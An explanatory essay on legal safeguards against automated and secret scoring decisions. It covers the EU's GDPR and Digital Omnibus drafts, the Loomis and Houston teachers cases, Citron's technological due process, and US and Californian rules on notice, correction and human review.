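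The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have resisted the first change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its apparent removal in March. The second change lasted until at least May, when a recital in a draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still allowed a company to automate a decision that a human could take. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept people's rights to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

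A proposed change to the rules on access requests could matter just as much, since CK's case depended on such a request. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might have used this to refuse a request from an applicant whose purpose was to get a loan. The Council's drafts refer instead to an abusive intention that the company can demonstrate, which is much safer for the applicant.

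The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *Digital Omnibus*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv attributes a pause in the Parliament's work to divisions within its largest political group. None of these changes is law, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

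### Two American answers to secret scores

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. People who challenge a government's use of a secret score usually rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Two courts reached opposite results in such challenges.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two of the charges that followed a drive-by shooting. The COMPAS model rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that owned COMPAS wouldn't reveal how it weighted the inputs, so Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate.

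The court answered that he could check the information that went in, because it came from his own answers and his criminal record. It also required that judges receive a written warning about the model's weaknesses, including its secrecy and doubts about how it classifies minority offenders. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

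A score can be wrong even when all its inputs are right. Suppose someone at the bank types 20 instead of 10 as the penalty for a missed payment. An applicant with an income of 80, one year at her address and one missed payment should score 20 + 40 + 2 − 10 = 52 and get a loan, but the bank's computer gives her 42. She can't find the mistake by checking her file, because every entry in it is right.

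*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned a school district that used a company's secret software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could end a teacher's contract because of a low score. The federal judge concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and let their due process claim go to trial. He rejected their separate claim that judging them by these scores was irrational. An authority can therefore apply a policy unfairly even when the policy is rational enough to pass legal review.

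The software also made mistakes hard to correct, because each teacher's score depended on the others'. In a much simplified version, three teachers' pupils improve by 4, 5 and 9 points, and each teacher's score is her pupils' improvement minus the average of 6. The second teacher scores −1. If the 9 should have been a 6, the average falls to 5 and her score rises to 0, even though her own pupils' results were recorded correctly. The district was reluctant to correct one score because it would have had to recalculate everyone's.

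The judge didn't order the company to reveal its software. In his view, the company could keep the software secret, but the district might then have to stop using it for such decisions. The case settled later that year, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

The two cases may be reconcilable because the score carried different weight in each. In Wisconsin, the score was supposed to be one consideration among several, and a judge had to give independent reasons for the sentence. In Houston, a low score could be enough for a teacher to lose her job. If that is the distinction, secrecy becomes less acceptable as the score carries more weight in the decision. The weakness of *Loomis* is that nobody can easily tell how much a judge who has seen the score relied on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained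 that the court itself had trouble understanding how COMPAS worked. Under the approach in CK's case, someone independent could at least have examined it.

### Technological due process

The legal scholar Danielle Citron had anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Under American law, an agency usually has to consult the public when it makes a general rule, and it owes a person notice and a hearing when it applies a rule to her. Citron argued that software blurs the line between making rules and applying them. Programmers who translate a policy into code can change it by mistake, and the computer then applies the new rule to thousands of people without either safeguard.

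Her main example was Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system that decided who got public benefits. Publishing the state's benefits policy wouldn't have revealed the errors, because they were only in the code.

Citron wanted such systems to record the rules they applied in each case, so that agencies could give people proper notice. She wanted hearing officers to learn how readily people defer to computers, and to explain in detail why they relied on one. She also wanted agencies to release the code and test it, and to avoid automating decisions that call for discretion. These proposals combine transparency about how the systems work with safeguards for the individual, and the record of rules would have helped both Loomis and the teachers.

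### Private companies in the United States

Due process binds governments but not banks, though federal credit law provides some similar protections. A lender that rejects an application must give the applicant specific reasons if she asks, and a credit bureau must normally investigate within about 30 days if she disputes an entry in her credit report. But the lender doesn't have to reconsider her application afterwards.

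California's regulations on automated decision-making technology go further. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those decisions. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology and, on request, explain how it worked in their case.

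The business must also let people opt out, unless one of several exceptions applies. One exception lets it instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who considers the information the person sends and has the authority to overturn the decision. An employer might not have to offer job applicants either option if its system only assesses their ability to do the job, works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The state's privacy law also exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't cover many bank loans.

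### What a procedure needs besides information

The table compares what these laws offer in addition to an explanation.

| | Notice that a system was used | Correction of data | A chance to respond | A reviewer who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not under this article | No | No | No |
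| *Loomis* | Yes, with warnings | Yes, for the inputs | Yes, at sentencing | Yes, the judge |
| US federal credit law | Notice of the refusal | Yes, through the credit bureau | Only to dispute entries | No |
| California's rules | Yes, before use | Yes | If the business offers an appeal | If the business offers an appeal |

Each safeguard depends on the ones before it. The bank refuses the neighbour because someone else's missed payment is on her file, which lowers her score from 52 points to 42. Without notice, she may think a loan officer used his judgement and never ask for her data. If she finds the false entry but can't get it removed, the next lender will refuse her too. If the bank removes it without reopening her application, she still has no loan.

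A hearing is useful even when every entry is correct, because the person affected may know something the formula didn't take into account. For example, a formula that counts only years at an address would miss that she had moved into a flat her family has owned for thirty years. The hearing doesn't have to be elaborate. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing what she could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden the safeguard would place on the government. By this reasoning, a phone call might be enough for a €10 contract but not for a prison sentence.

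How useful the other requirements are depends on what the reviewer has the power to do. A reviewer who may only put the same figures into the same formula will get 42 again. A reviewer who may also correct the entries can help the neighbour, but not someone who complains that the formula ignores an important fact. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer should have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

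This raises Loi and colleagues' worry about exceptions again, since a reviewer who can depart from the formula might favour people who argue well. The bank could reduce that risk by publishing the grounds on which reviewers may change a result and recording the reasons for each change. It should also check the appeals they reject, for example by having a second team decide 200 of them again without seeing the first result. If the team finds false entries in 40 of them, the right to contest seldom helps people who are right.
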